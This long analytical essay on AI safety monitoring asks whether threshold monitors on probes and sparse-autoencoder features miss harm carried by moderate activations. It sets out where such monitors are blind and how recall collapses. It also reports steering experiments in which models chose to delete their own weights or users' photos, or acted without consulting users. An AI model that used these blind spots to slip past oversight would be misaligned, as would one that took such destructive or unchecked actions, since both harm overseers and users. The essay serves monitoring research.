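Epidemiologists have used this model for some time. In *Variance of age-specific log incidence decomposition (VALID)*, Hopper, Dowty and colleagues (2023) build a general account of disease risk on it. In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, Hingorani (2025) uses it to explain Rose's paradox. Hingorani writes that when a risk factor is normally distributed and risk rises log-linearly (by a constant multiple for each unit increase in the factor), more cases arise among the near-average majority than among the few people at the extremes.

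This leaves out the slope. The typical genetic score that Hingorani examines separates future patients from everyone else by only 0.4 standard deviations, and it detects 11% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. Hingorani's benchmark for a good test has curves of the same shape but 2.5 standard deviations apart, and it detects 80% at the same false-positive rate. It would detect 57% at a 1% rate. So the shapes alone don't produce the paradox. Clayton is more accurate in saying that early hopes of targeting people at high risk failed because the predictions were not good enough.

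The claim that most cases come from the middle therefore holds for weak predictors, and it becomes less true as the predictor improves. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, also acknowledges that the high-risk approach can be more efficient for diseases whose cases arise largely in the high-risk group.

Hingorani also warns that the common way of plotting such data, with risk on a linear scale against percentile, produces a line that rises steeply near the right-hand edge, as though the top few percent were a separate and dangerous group. The same data form a straight line when risk is plotted on a logarithmic scale against the score in standard deviations. A monitor whose risk follows such a straight line has no natural place for its threshold.

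### How far to trust the table

The first weak point is the exponential curve, because no probability can exceed 1. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and β is 4, the formula places 19% of the harmful conversations at scores where the chance of harm would have to exceed 100%. We can fix this by letting the odds of harm (the chance that a conversation is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't) grow exponentially instead. The harmless scores then follow an exact standard normal distribution, and the harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by β. The recall and AUROC in the table remain correct as long as the threshold flags 1% of harmless conversations.

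Flagging 1% of harmless conversations is nearly the same as flagging 1% of all conversations when harm is rare, but not when it is common. If 5% of conversations are harmful, a monitor that flags only 1% of all conversations can catch at most a fifth of the harmful ones, even if every flag is correct.

β also depends on the traffic as well as the probe. Austin and Steyerberg stress that a predictor with the same effect per unit discriminates better in a more varied population. Take a probe with a β of 3 on general traffic, and move it to a narrower service where its scores vary half as much. If a given rise in the raw score still multiplies the risk by the same amount, β falls to 1.5. Recall at a 1% flag rate drops from 75% to 20%.

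The assumption that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out matters even more. *Genomic Prediction of 16 Complex Disease Risks* gives the AUROC for two normal curves of different widths:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the harmless ones. Keep the AUROC at 0.92 and the harmless scores standard normal, and change only σ₁. If it is 1, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 37%, as in the table. If it is 2, some of the harmful scores reach far into the tail and recall is 66%. If it is 0.5, they cluster just short of the threshold and recall is 7%.

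A real probe can differ widely from the table. For the AgentDecept falsification probe, which has an AUROC of 0.979, the equal-width model predicts a recall of 71% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual recall is 18.9%. A shortfall like this could occur if the deceptive scores are narrowly clustered, or if a few honest runs have unusually high scores that push the threshold up. Austin and Steyerberg found in simulations that the AUROC formula worked fairly well for several kinds of non-normal score and worst for log-normal ones, which have a long upper tail. But a model that gives the correct AUROC can still be badly wrong about the top 1% of scores. The table is therefore a guide to how recall changes as a predictor improves, but a poor way to convert a published AUROC into a recall.

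### Activations with other shapes

The claim that moderate activations account for most of a feature's influence is about tokens. Here x is the feature's activation and r(x) is its effect on the model's output. Nonzero activations are all positive and usually cluster near zero, so the case of a normal distribution doesn't apply directly.

A convenient alternative is the exponential distribution, f(x) = e^(−x), in which each further unit of activation is rarer by the same factor. Let the effect be proportional to the activation, so that r(x) = x. The top fraction p of activations begins at t = ln(1/p), and working out the integral gives

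share of the top p = p · (1 + ln(1/p))

The top 1% of activations accounts for 0.01 × 5.605, or 5.6%, of the total effect. The top 10% accounts for 33%. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, the top 1% accounts for 16%.

The tail could be thinner. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, draws feature strengths from a normal distribution and replaces negative values with zero. If that distribution is centred on zero, the nonzero strengths form the right half of a bell curve, and the top 1% accounts for even less of the effect. The tail could also be much thicker, as it often is for wealth. In a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the share of values above x falls as 1/x^α. If the effect is proportional to strength and α is above 1, the top fraction p of values accounts for p^(1 − 1/α) of the total effect.

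| Distribution of activations | Proportional effect: top 1% | Proportional effect: top 10% | Squared effect: top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a bell curve | 3.6% | 26% | 8.5% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 33% | 16% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% | No fixed share |

The last cell has no number because the total is infinite. In real data, the share would slowly approach 100% as the sample grew.

If effect is proportional to activation, moderate activations carry most of the effect under all three distributions. Only an extremely thick tail reverses this. With α at 1.16, the value at which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the top 1% of activations carries 53% of the effect.

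The squared effect is based on *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which defines a feature's importance as its average squared activation. This approximates how much worse the autoencoder's reconstruction would be without the feature, but the effect on behaviour may follow a different rule. The same paper reports, from informal inspection, that the distribution of a single feature's activations often has several peaks, especially in early layers. None of the smooth curves above can have several peaks, so the percentages only show how much the answer depends on the shape of the distribution.

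Harm could also begin abruptly. Suppose a feature does no harm until its activation passes some level u. If u is above the monitor's threshold t, the monitor catches all of the harm, even if 99% of activations are moderate and carry nearly all of the feature's total influence. If u is below t, the monitor misses some harm. When every activation above u does equal harm, the share caught is the fraction of activations above t divided by the fraction above u. For example, if harm begins at the top 5% of activations, a monitor that acts on the top 1% catches a fifth of the harm.

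If activations are exponentially distributed, the top 1% can account for 5.6%, 16% or 100% of the harm, depending only on r. Even a careful count of activations at each level therefore cannot determine how much harm lies below a threshold.

### Which harms to count

Recall gives every harmful conversation the same weight, but r(x) can include severity. In the normal case, suppose β is 2 and the average severity of a harmful conversation increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each standard deviation of score. Weighting by severity then moves the center of the bell curve of harm from 2 to 3 standard deviations. The top 1% of scores contains 37% of the harmful conversations, but those conversations do 75% of the harm. If severity instead falls at the same rate, perhaps because the most capable attackers disguise their requests best, the center moves to 1 and the top 1% accounts for 9% of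 the harm.

A harmful request that the model refuses does little damage, whether or not a monitor flags it, so flagging matters more for requests the model answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that a linear probe flagged refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The ratio rose to 8.1 when the researchers reset the threshold on a different collection of ordinary prompts.

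Suppose a probe flags 64 of 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 20 of 100 that it answered. Its recall over all harmful requests is 42%, but it flags only 20% of the answered ones. If refusals are concentrated at high scores, r(x) is lower there than it would be if every harmful request counted, and a larger share of the remaining harm lies below the threshold.

### False alarms when harm is rare

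The number of false alarms a monitor raises for each harmful exchange it catches depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor has 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 75 harmful exchanges and raises 99,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,334 is real. Clayton gives a rule for rare events that leads to the same result. The ratio of true to false alarms is the base rate times the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which here is 0.00001 × (75% / 1%), or 0.00075.

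Some real rates are higher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The same monitor would raise about 133 false alarms for each true one at the first rate and 27 at the second.

Operators can raise the threshold. The next table applies the normal model to the 10 million exchanges and shows how many of the 100 harmful ones a monitor catches at four settings:

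| False-positive rate | False alarms | Caught, β = 1 | Caught, β = 2 | Caught, β = 3 | Caught, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 39 | 76 | 96 | Almost 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 37 | 75 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2 | 14 | 46 | 82 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Under 1 | 4 | 24 | 61 |

For the monitor with a β of 3, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% prevents about 99,000 false alarms but loses two-thirds of the catches. To catch 75 harmful exchanges with only 1,000 false alarms, a monitor would need a β of about 4.4, or an AUROC of 0.999. *Predictive genetic testing for the identification of high-risk groups*, a simulation study, similarly found that in medicine no cut-off gives a useful combination of recall and reliable alarms unless the AUROC is high.

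In the first two rows of the table, lowering the threshold from the top 1% to the top 10% adds 900,000 false alarms. A monitor with a β of 3 makes 21 more catches, at about 43,000 false alarms each, compared with about 1,300 for each catch in the top 1%. For a monitor with a β of 1, the figures are about 30,000 and 11,000. The moderate range is a worse place to look for harm than the top 1% in both cases, by a factor of more than 30 for the stronger monitor and about 3 for the weaker one. A monitor that is weak enough to leave most of the harm in the moderate range still can't find it there without a large number of false alarms per catch.

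All of these rates are per exchange. A monitor that checks a session repeatedly can raise a false alarm at each check. With a 1% false-positive rate per check and 100 independent checks, 63% of harmless sessions would set it off at least once. Successive readings in one session are rarely independent, which lowers that figure, but sessions can also be far longer. In one test set used by *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the longest of the 3,217 harmless sessions was 1.02 million tokens.

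## Which activation levels carry a feature's influence

The argument against threshold monitors starts from the claim that most of a feature's total effect on a model's outputs comes from moderate activations. This is true for several smooth distributions of activation levels if effect is proportional to activation, but real features may not meet either condition.

### The expected-value plot

Almost all of a feature's activations are low. *Curve Detectors* shows this for a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to curves at a particular angle. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and higher activations are exponentially rarer. Its strong responses are too rare to see on an ordinary histogram, so someone looking at one might doubt that the neuron has much to do with curves.

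The paper's remedy is to multiply each level's frequency by the level itself. If p(x) is how common activation x is, the new curve has height x · p(x). The area under it between two levels, divided by the whole area, is the share of the feature's total activation that those levels supply. Here is the calculation for an invented feature that is active on 1,000 tokens:

| Activation | Tokens | Share of total activation | Effect per unit of activation | Share of total effect |
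|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 65% | 0.2 | 23% |
| 4 | 90 | 26% | 1 | 46% |
| 12 | 10 | 9% | 2 | 31% |

An expected-value plot shows the third column, which matches the last column only if a unit of activation has the same effect at every level. In this example, strong activations have more effect per unit, so the top 1% accounts for 31% of the effect rather than the 9% in the third column. It would account for more than half if its effect per unit were above 4.5.

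One of the researchers hand-sorted more than 800 images, drawn evenly from across the neuron's activation range, to see what it responds to at each level. The strongest activations came from clean curves. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly off-angle or broken by a corner. Clean and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total when weighted by activation, and some of the rest were faint curves that the researcher had missed.

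The paper treats expected value as a conservative estimate of how much strong activations matter, because some layers of such networks pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood. But if the neuron's nonzero activations are exponentially distributed, the top 1% supply only 5.6% of the total, as calculated earlier. They would need about 17 times as much effect per unit of activation as the others to carry half of the neuron's influence.

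### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues brought the method to language models. Their Arabic-script feature is a good test case because a program can recognise Arabic characters, so nobody has to judge by eye what the feature responds to. Only 25% of the tokens that weakly activated the feature were Arabic. This was less of a concern once the expected-value plot showed that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

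The faint activations were also informative. A token that barely activates the feature is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a token picked at random, because Arabic is so rare in the training text. When a concept is rare, a weak activation can be strong evidence for it even if most weak activations occur on other text.

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect is probably proportional to its activation. The feature's layer feeds almost directly into the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Apart from one rescaling step, doubling the feature's activation doubles what it adds to each logit.

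Larger models put the feature's output through many more layers, but Bricken and colleagues give reasons to expect larger activations to have larger effects there too. Many of the paths through a model are linear, and by continuity the effect has to grow with the activation when the activation is small enough. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. The continuity argument also helps least with extreme activations, where a departure from proportionality would matter most.

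Even in a one-layer model, an effect that is proportional in logits isn't proportional in probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 98% only to 99.7%. If the strongest activations tend to occur where the next token is already highly probable, they may change the model's output less per unit of activation than moderate ones do. In that case, the expected-value plot would exaggerate the importance of the strongest activations.

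Bricken and colleagues also set the feature to zero throughout a passage and marked which tokens the model then predicted less well. They did this for passages from two parts of the feature's range, one with about half the activation of the other at the central token. In both, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

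This is good evidence that half-strength activations influence the model's output, but it doesn't show what share of the feature's total influence they carry. The comparison consists of example passages and doesn't add up the influence at each activation level. Setting the feature to zero throughout a passage also removes its weak and strong activations together. Half strength may itself be extreme. If activations are exponentially distributed, the largest of 50,000 nonzero values is typically about 11 times the average. Half of that is about 5.5 times the average, which is still in the top 1%, since the top 1% begins at 4.6 times.

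### What weak activations mean

A moderate activation might be a weaker case of the same thing, a case of something broader, or noise. All three occur.

The DNA feature in the same one-layer model is an example of the first. It responds to sequences of the letters A, C, G and T, and all ten random examples above a strength of 6 were DNA. At lower strengths, its activations often didn't match the researchers' automatic check for DNA. When they examined these mismatches, the feature was right in all but two, and had responded to sequences that the check missed because of a space or some punctuation. It also fired on 5'-, a conventional prefix for a DNA sequence. The prefix isn't DNA, but turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

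The model's Hebrew feature is less specific at low activations, where it also responds to other languages with their own scripts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may be similar, since it responds faintly to other San Francisco landmarks.

Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range of features and neurons, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal bands. An annotator who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored 412 bands on how well they fitted a single interpretation. Bands with stronger activations fitted better. One possible reason is that a learned direction sits at a slight angle to the direction the model uses. Suppose that the angle is 15 degrees, that the tilt is towards an unrelated concept, and that a feature's reading is how far the activations point along the learned direction. Then the unrelated concept at a strength of 10 produces a reading of 2.6,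 since sin 15° is 0.26. A moderate reading on a deception feature could therefore come from a strong activation of an unrelated concept, and any influence it had would not be towards deception.

Newer autoencoders set the faintest activations to zero. In the JumpReLU design, each feature has its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured how far active features exceed their thresholds in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. At the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the model, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Moderate activations in an autoencoder like this are mostly well above the threshold, which counts against dismissing them as noise.

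Those two figures are close to what an exponential distribution starting at the gate would give. If every feature had that shape, its top 1% would supply only about 3% of its total activation, less than the 5.6% without a gate, because every value that clears the gate is at least as large as the gate. So on an expected-value plot, gating makes moderate activations look even more important. But Karne pooled the readings of many features and did not measure their effect on the output. When a feature clears its gate, the autoencoder uses it to rebuild the activations, but the model itself may make little use of it. The gate also doesn't change the model, so whatever lies below the gate is still in the activations, where a probe can detect it but a monitor on gated features can't.

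Karne also has evidence that features respond to more than their labels suggest. Karne looked for features that fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not on one of the Serbian versions, and checked 60 such misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences unrelated to its label.

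A feature can also keep its meaning over its whole range. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small model that sorts news articles into four topics. They grouped articles by a feature's highest activation in each, then plotted the average probability the model gave to each topic. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the probability of "Sports" was high at every activation level. This correlation doesn't show that the feature influenced the classification. An article with a few match statistics probably contains plenty of other signs of sport, so the model might have classified it correctly without this feature.

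The top 1% boundary between moderate and extreme activations doesn't mark a change in a feature's meaning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting examples above a cut-off tends to yield ones that barely pass it, so a small change in the cut-off can make a feature appear to mean something different. If activations are exponentially distributed, half of the top 1% are less than 15% above the boundary. Many extreme activations are therefore barely stronger than the strongest moderate ones, and a feature whose meaning changes gradually will mean much the same on either side.

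### Whether effect per unit is constant

The assumption behind the expected-value plot can be written down exactly. Let f be a feature's strength at some token and g the model's sensitivity there, meaning how much the output changes per unit of the feature. To a first approximation, removing the feature changes the output by f · g, and the average over many tokens splits into two parts:

average of f · g = (average of f) × (average of g) + covariance of f and g

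If sensitivity is the same at every level, the covariance is zero and only total activation matters. If the model is more sensitive where the feature is stronger, the covariance is positive and strong activations contribute disproportionately to the feature's influence. If the covariance is negative, weak activations do.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) computed both parts for features in four language models, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. When they removed features one at a time, the covariance was larger in magnitude than the other part for a substantial share of them. The approximation seems sound enough for this purpose, since it predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases where removing a feature had any effect.

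So effect per unit often varies a good deal. It is less clear how this changes the split between moderate and extreme activations, because the averages include prompts on which the feature is zero. A feature might be active only where the model is sensitive to it, with the same sensitivity at every nonzero activation. The covariance would then be large, but the expected-value plot would still give the right shares. Checking this would require computing the average of f · g separately for each band of activations, which takes only one extra pass through the model per prompt.

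### Comparing one feature with another

The claim about moderate activations is about different activation levels of a single feature. Most of the evidence on activation and influence comes from comparing different features, so it doesn't apply directly to this claim.

Across features, activation size is a poor guide to effect. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set some of Gemma 2 9B's features to zero on questions the model had answered correctly. Removing the ten features with the highest average activation left 91.8% of the answers correct, while removing the ten with the highest product of activation and sensitivity left 51.2% correct. Activation size was still somewhat informative, since removing the ten active features with the lowest average activation left 98.5% correct.

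In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, a model from the same family, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large, so the 23rd feature had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, as an illustration, but it shows that influence has a sign as well as a size. A plot of total activation adds up opposing effects as if they all helped. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding the same direction to a model had different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

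A feature can also fire regularly without having much effect on the output. Sarkar and Deka (*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, 2026) compared autoencoders with about 16,000 to about a million features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features that fired with any regularity grew 15.6-fold, while the number with an appreciable effect grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The figure of 328 is arbitrary, because they set the threshold for an appreciable effect so that 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder would pass. Larger autoencoders also tend to split one concept among several features, each of which may then fall below the threshold.

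Sarkar and Deka found similarly slow growth in three autoencoder designs. When the autoencoders were made 16 times larger, the number of features with an appreciable effect grew by a factor of only 1.32 to 1.56. Their score averages a feature's effect over all prompts, including those on which the feature is zero, so a rare feature can match a common one only by having a larger effect each time it fires. A deception feature, which should be rare in ordinary traffic, could therefore fall below the threshold even if it had a strong effect whenever it fired.

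Ranking features by measured effect can also be misleading. Some models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries of the activation list, often at particular tokens. They are unrelated to the top 1% of a feature's range. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can build that direction from many different sets of features, and each training run produces a different set. The parts of these features that point in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature looks important even though its direction is largely an accident of training.

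In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred. Two Gemma 2 models were largely free of the problem even without this step. So anyone who measures a feature's influence by deleting it should first check that the feature also appears in a second autoencoder.

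### An experiment that nobody seems to have published

A direct test would remove only the low, middle or top band of a feature's activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes. No published experiment appears to do this for deception, harmful intent or any other safety-relevant feature. The evidence that moderate activations carry most of the influence of such features is therefore indirect. It consists of the shape of typical activation distributions, one Arabic-script feature in a very small model, and the size of the correction that would be needed to overturn the claim.

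The experiment looks feasible. Researchers would run the model on prompts that sometimes lead it to deceive, and set the feature to zero only at tokens where its activation falls within the chosen band. They would leave the other features and the autoencoder's error unchanged, and count how often the model still deceives. As a control, they would make edits of the same size in random directions to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

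Anyone testing this would have to decide what removing an extreme activation means. Setting it to zero removes all of its influence, including the part that a moderate activation would have had. Trimming it to the boundary of the extreme range removes only the excess. If activations are exponentially distributed, zeroing the top 1% removes 5.6% of the total activation, while trimming them removes 1%. Zeroing suits the claim about total influence, whereas trimming tests whether the model would behave better if the feature never became extreme.

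The effects of removing each band separately may not add up to the effect of removing the whole feature. Changing one token alters what the model writes next, which changes the feature's later activations. Related features can also compensate for the missing one. The Arabic-script feature often fails to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. If deception features overlap in the same way, removing any one band might change little even when the concept has a large effect.

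Sample size is another obstacle. If a feature is nonzero on one token in 1,000, the top 1% of its nonzero activations occur once in 100,000 tokens, and collecting 1,000 of them takes about 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Text full of deception would supply them much faster, but it would also shift the percentiles, because an activation strength in the top 1% for ordinary traffic might be common in deceptive transcripts. The researchers would need to set the bands using ordinary traffic first and then apply them to the deceptive transcripts.

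## Whether influence at moderate levels amounts to risk

Even if moderate activations account for most of a feature's influence, they may not account for most of the risk. The harm an activation causes depends on how close the model already is to behaving harmfully.

### How a small push tips a choice

Suppose a model has a harmless and a harmful way to continue, and always takes the one with the higher logit (the raw score behind its probability). A feature that adds 0.5 to the harmful option's logit shifts the probabilities but not the choice if the harmless option leads by 3, and reverses the choice if the lead is only 0.2. In a large service, a feature that leaves most answers unchanged can therefore still change thousands of them, because some leads will be very small.

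How many it changes depends on the distribution of the leads. In the invented example below, the leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The total influence is the same in both columns (8,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 × 4).

| Average lead of the harmless option | Choices tipped by 8,000 pushes of 0.5 | Choices tipped by 1,000 pushes of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 790 | 477 |
| 6 | 13 | 157 |

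When the two options are evenly matched, the weak pushes do more harm. The strong pushes can turn only about 500 of their 1,000 choices harmful, because the rest already were. When the harmless option leads by 6 on average, the strong pushes do 12 times as much harm, because a weak push seldom closes the gap. Safety training tries to create wide leads like this for the most serious harms, such as helping with a weapon. The options may often be closer when the choice is whether to flatter a user.

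Many deployed models pick each token at random according to its probability, which removes the sharp tipping point, but strong influence still has a disproportionate effect on rare harms. Adding δ to a logit multiplies a small probability by about e^δ, so adding 0.5 raises a one-in-a-million chance to 1.6 in a million, while adding 4 raises it to 55 in a million. Per unit added, the larger change raises the probability about ten times as much.

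Random choice also means that very unlikely harms happen if enough people use the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer.

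Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about belittling people, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A feature's weak influence that is harmless with one wording could therefore contribute to a harmful answer with another.

### Dose-response curves from steering

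Researchers can test for proportionality by steering a model at increasing strengths and recording what it does, much as a toxicologist gives increasing doses.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire changed almost linearly with steering strength. They built directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in answers across steering strengths. However, they had chosen the layer to steer in each model by how it responded to steering strength, which made orderly curves more likely.

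The curves in Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, are much less regular. Yap steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model along directions for five traits and ran it as an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. There were 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, or 1,800 runs. Effects are in standard deviations:

- **Autonomy** rose smoothly and then collapsed. At a dose of 2, the agent's average number of calls to tools other than asking the user went from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario, an effect of 1.01. At 3 the effect was 1.04, and above 5 the agent stopped using tools altogether. Deference had a curve of the same type with a narrower useful range.
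- **Eagerness to use tools** changed abruptly. At a dose of 2, the share of scenarios with no tool calls got worse, from 38% to 58%. At 3, the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 unsteered, and 88% of them were web searches.
- **Persistence and risk-taking** only suppressed behaviour. The agent asked the user for help less often but did not do more on its own instead, at any dose.

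Yap found that all five directions mainly changed how readily the agent acted without consulting the user, so these five results are not independent. Most of the evidence also comes from only three doses, so the shapes of the dose-response curves are approximate.

The effective range of steering strengths can be very narrow. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction that separates descriptions of pain from fear, sadness and other controls. They added it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned for a task with two buttons. When one button would delete every copy of the model's weights and the other did nothing, the model chose deletion 5% of the time without steering, 15% at half the main steering strength and 75% at the main strength. If the rate had risen linearly, it would have been 40% at half strength. At 1.5 times the main strength,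 the model's choices depended on which button was listed first. Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that the signal has to pass a gate before it affects behaviour.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that responses to steering were nearly all-or-nothing. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and technical tasks while boosting a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it stayed on topic. Low boosts had almost no effect, and high ones produced nonsense. In between, answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. The level at which this happened varied so much between features that McKenzie and colleagues had to calibrate each one separately, looking for the boost that gave an average score of 30. That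 average doesn't show how the answers split. If on-topic answers score 90 and derailed ones 0, an average of 30 means that a third of the answers are on topic and the rest are derailed.

A model can also correct itself while it is still being steered. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and made a better second attempt.

The straight lines and the jumps differ partly because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues calculated the expected rating on each question, weighting every possible answer by its probability. The other three studies looked at what the model did or wrote. An expected rating moves with every small shift in the probabilities. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3, a small push might change that to 55% and 45%. The expected rating falls from 3.60 to 3.55, but the most likely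 answer is still 4.

If millions of people get randomly sampled answers, the expected rating is what they receive on average, so a nearly straight line for that rating is good evidence about slight bias spread over many answers. The curves for choices and actions are more relevant to a single destructive act, and these often stay flat at low doses and then jump.

### What steering leaves open

Activation that researchers add may differ from activation the model produces itself. Researchers usually add the same amount at every token, regardless of the text, while natural activation comes and goes along with many related features. Tagliabue and colleagues have the clearest evidence that this difference matters. Their pain direction also becomes active without steering when a user insults or manipulates the model. In 140 such conversations, they offered the model a button that would delete the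 user's photos. The model chose it in none of 560 trials, compared with 75% under steering. A milder harmful option might have given a different result, but the 75% figure clearly does not apply to natural activations.

Some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering with random directions of the same size led to the photo deletion in 13% of trials. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. So a rising rate of harmful choices doesn't necessarily mean that the model increasingly prefers harm.

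An activation's effect also depends on where it occurs. At a dose of 2, Yap's autonomy direction had an effect of 1.01 when added at every token, 0.61 when added only at prompt tokens, and 0.02 when added only at answer tokens. The choice between acting and asking was apparently settled before the model began its answer. This may be peculiar to Qwen's unusual design, but it shows that equally strong activations can have very different effects.

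A direction can predict a behaviour even if steering along it doesn't produce that behaviour. Yap's probes predicted risk-taking and eagerness to use tools about equally well, accounting for 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation. Steering along the tool-use direction made the agent use more tools, but steering along the risk-taking direction only suppressed behaviour. A moderate reading that reliably accompanies harm is therefore worth monitoring even if removing it would change nothing, while a reading with a large influence on harmless answers is not.

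### Harms that add up and harms done by one act

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates two problems that call for different safeguards. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The other problem is catastrophes, where something irreversible happens before anyone can retrain.

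Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

The total loss grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks, falling to a tenth as T goes from 10,000 decisions to a million. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a model gives ten million answers between retrainings and a bad answer costs at most one cent, ρk is $100,000. If one answer can cost a billion dollars, ρk is too large for the bound to be a useful guarantee.

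The guarantee also depends on a training objective that correctly identifies bad decisions. Even then, the proof covers only simpler kinds of model than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

Many low-stakes decisions can add up to harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still ruin such a world "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people did not understand what each step was doing. Flattery and political bias could do damage of this kind, since a slight slant that is trivial in one answer may matter when repeated across a billion.

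Expected harm is a sum, so moderate activations add to it whether the harm builds up from many small effects or comes from one severe act. When small harms accumulate, weak pushes often affect decisions that were already close, and the assumption that risk is proportional to influence may be roughly right. For severe acts, the model should usually be far from acting, so a moderate push adds little risk. An operator who discovers a slight bias after a month can also retrain the model with little harm done, whereas an alarm about a database deletion is useful only if it comes before the deletion.

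### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

There is good evidence that, for severe acts, ordinary cases are a poor guide to the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behaviour over a large deployment from a much smaller test. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful answers, so counting failures is useless. They instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, which can be informative even when it is tiny.

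The method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences among small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above it.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 exceeds is the forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000.

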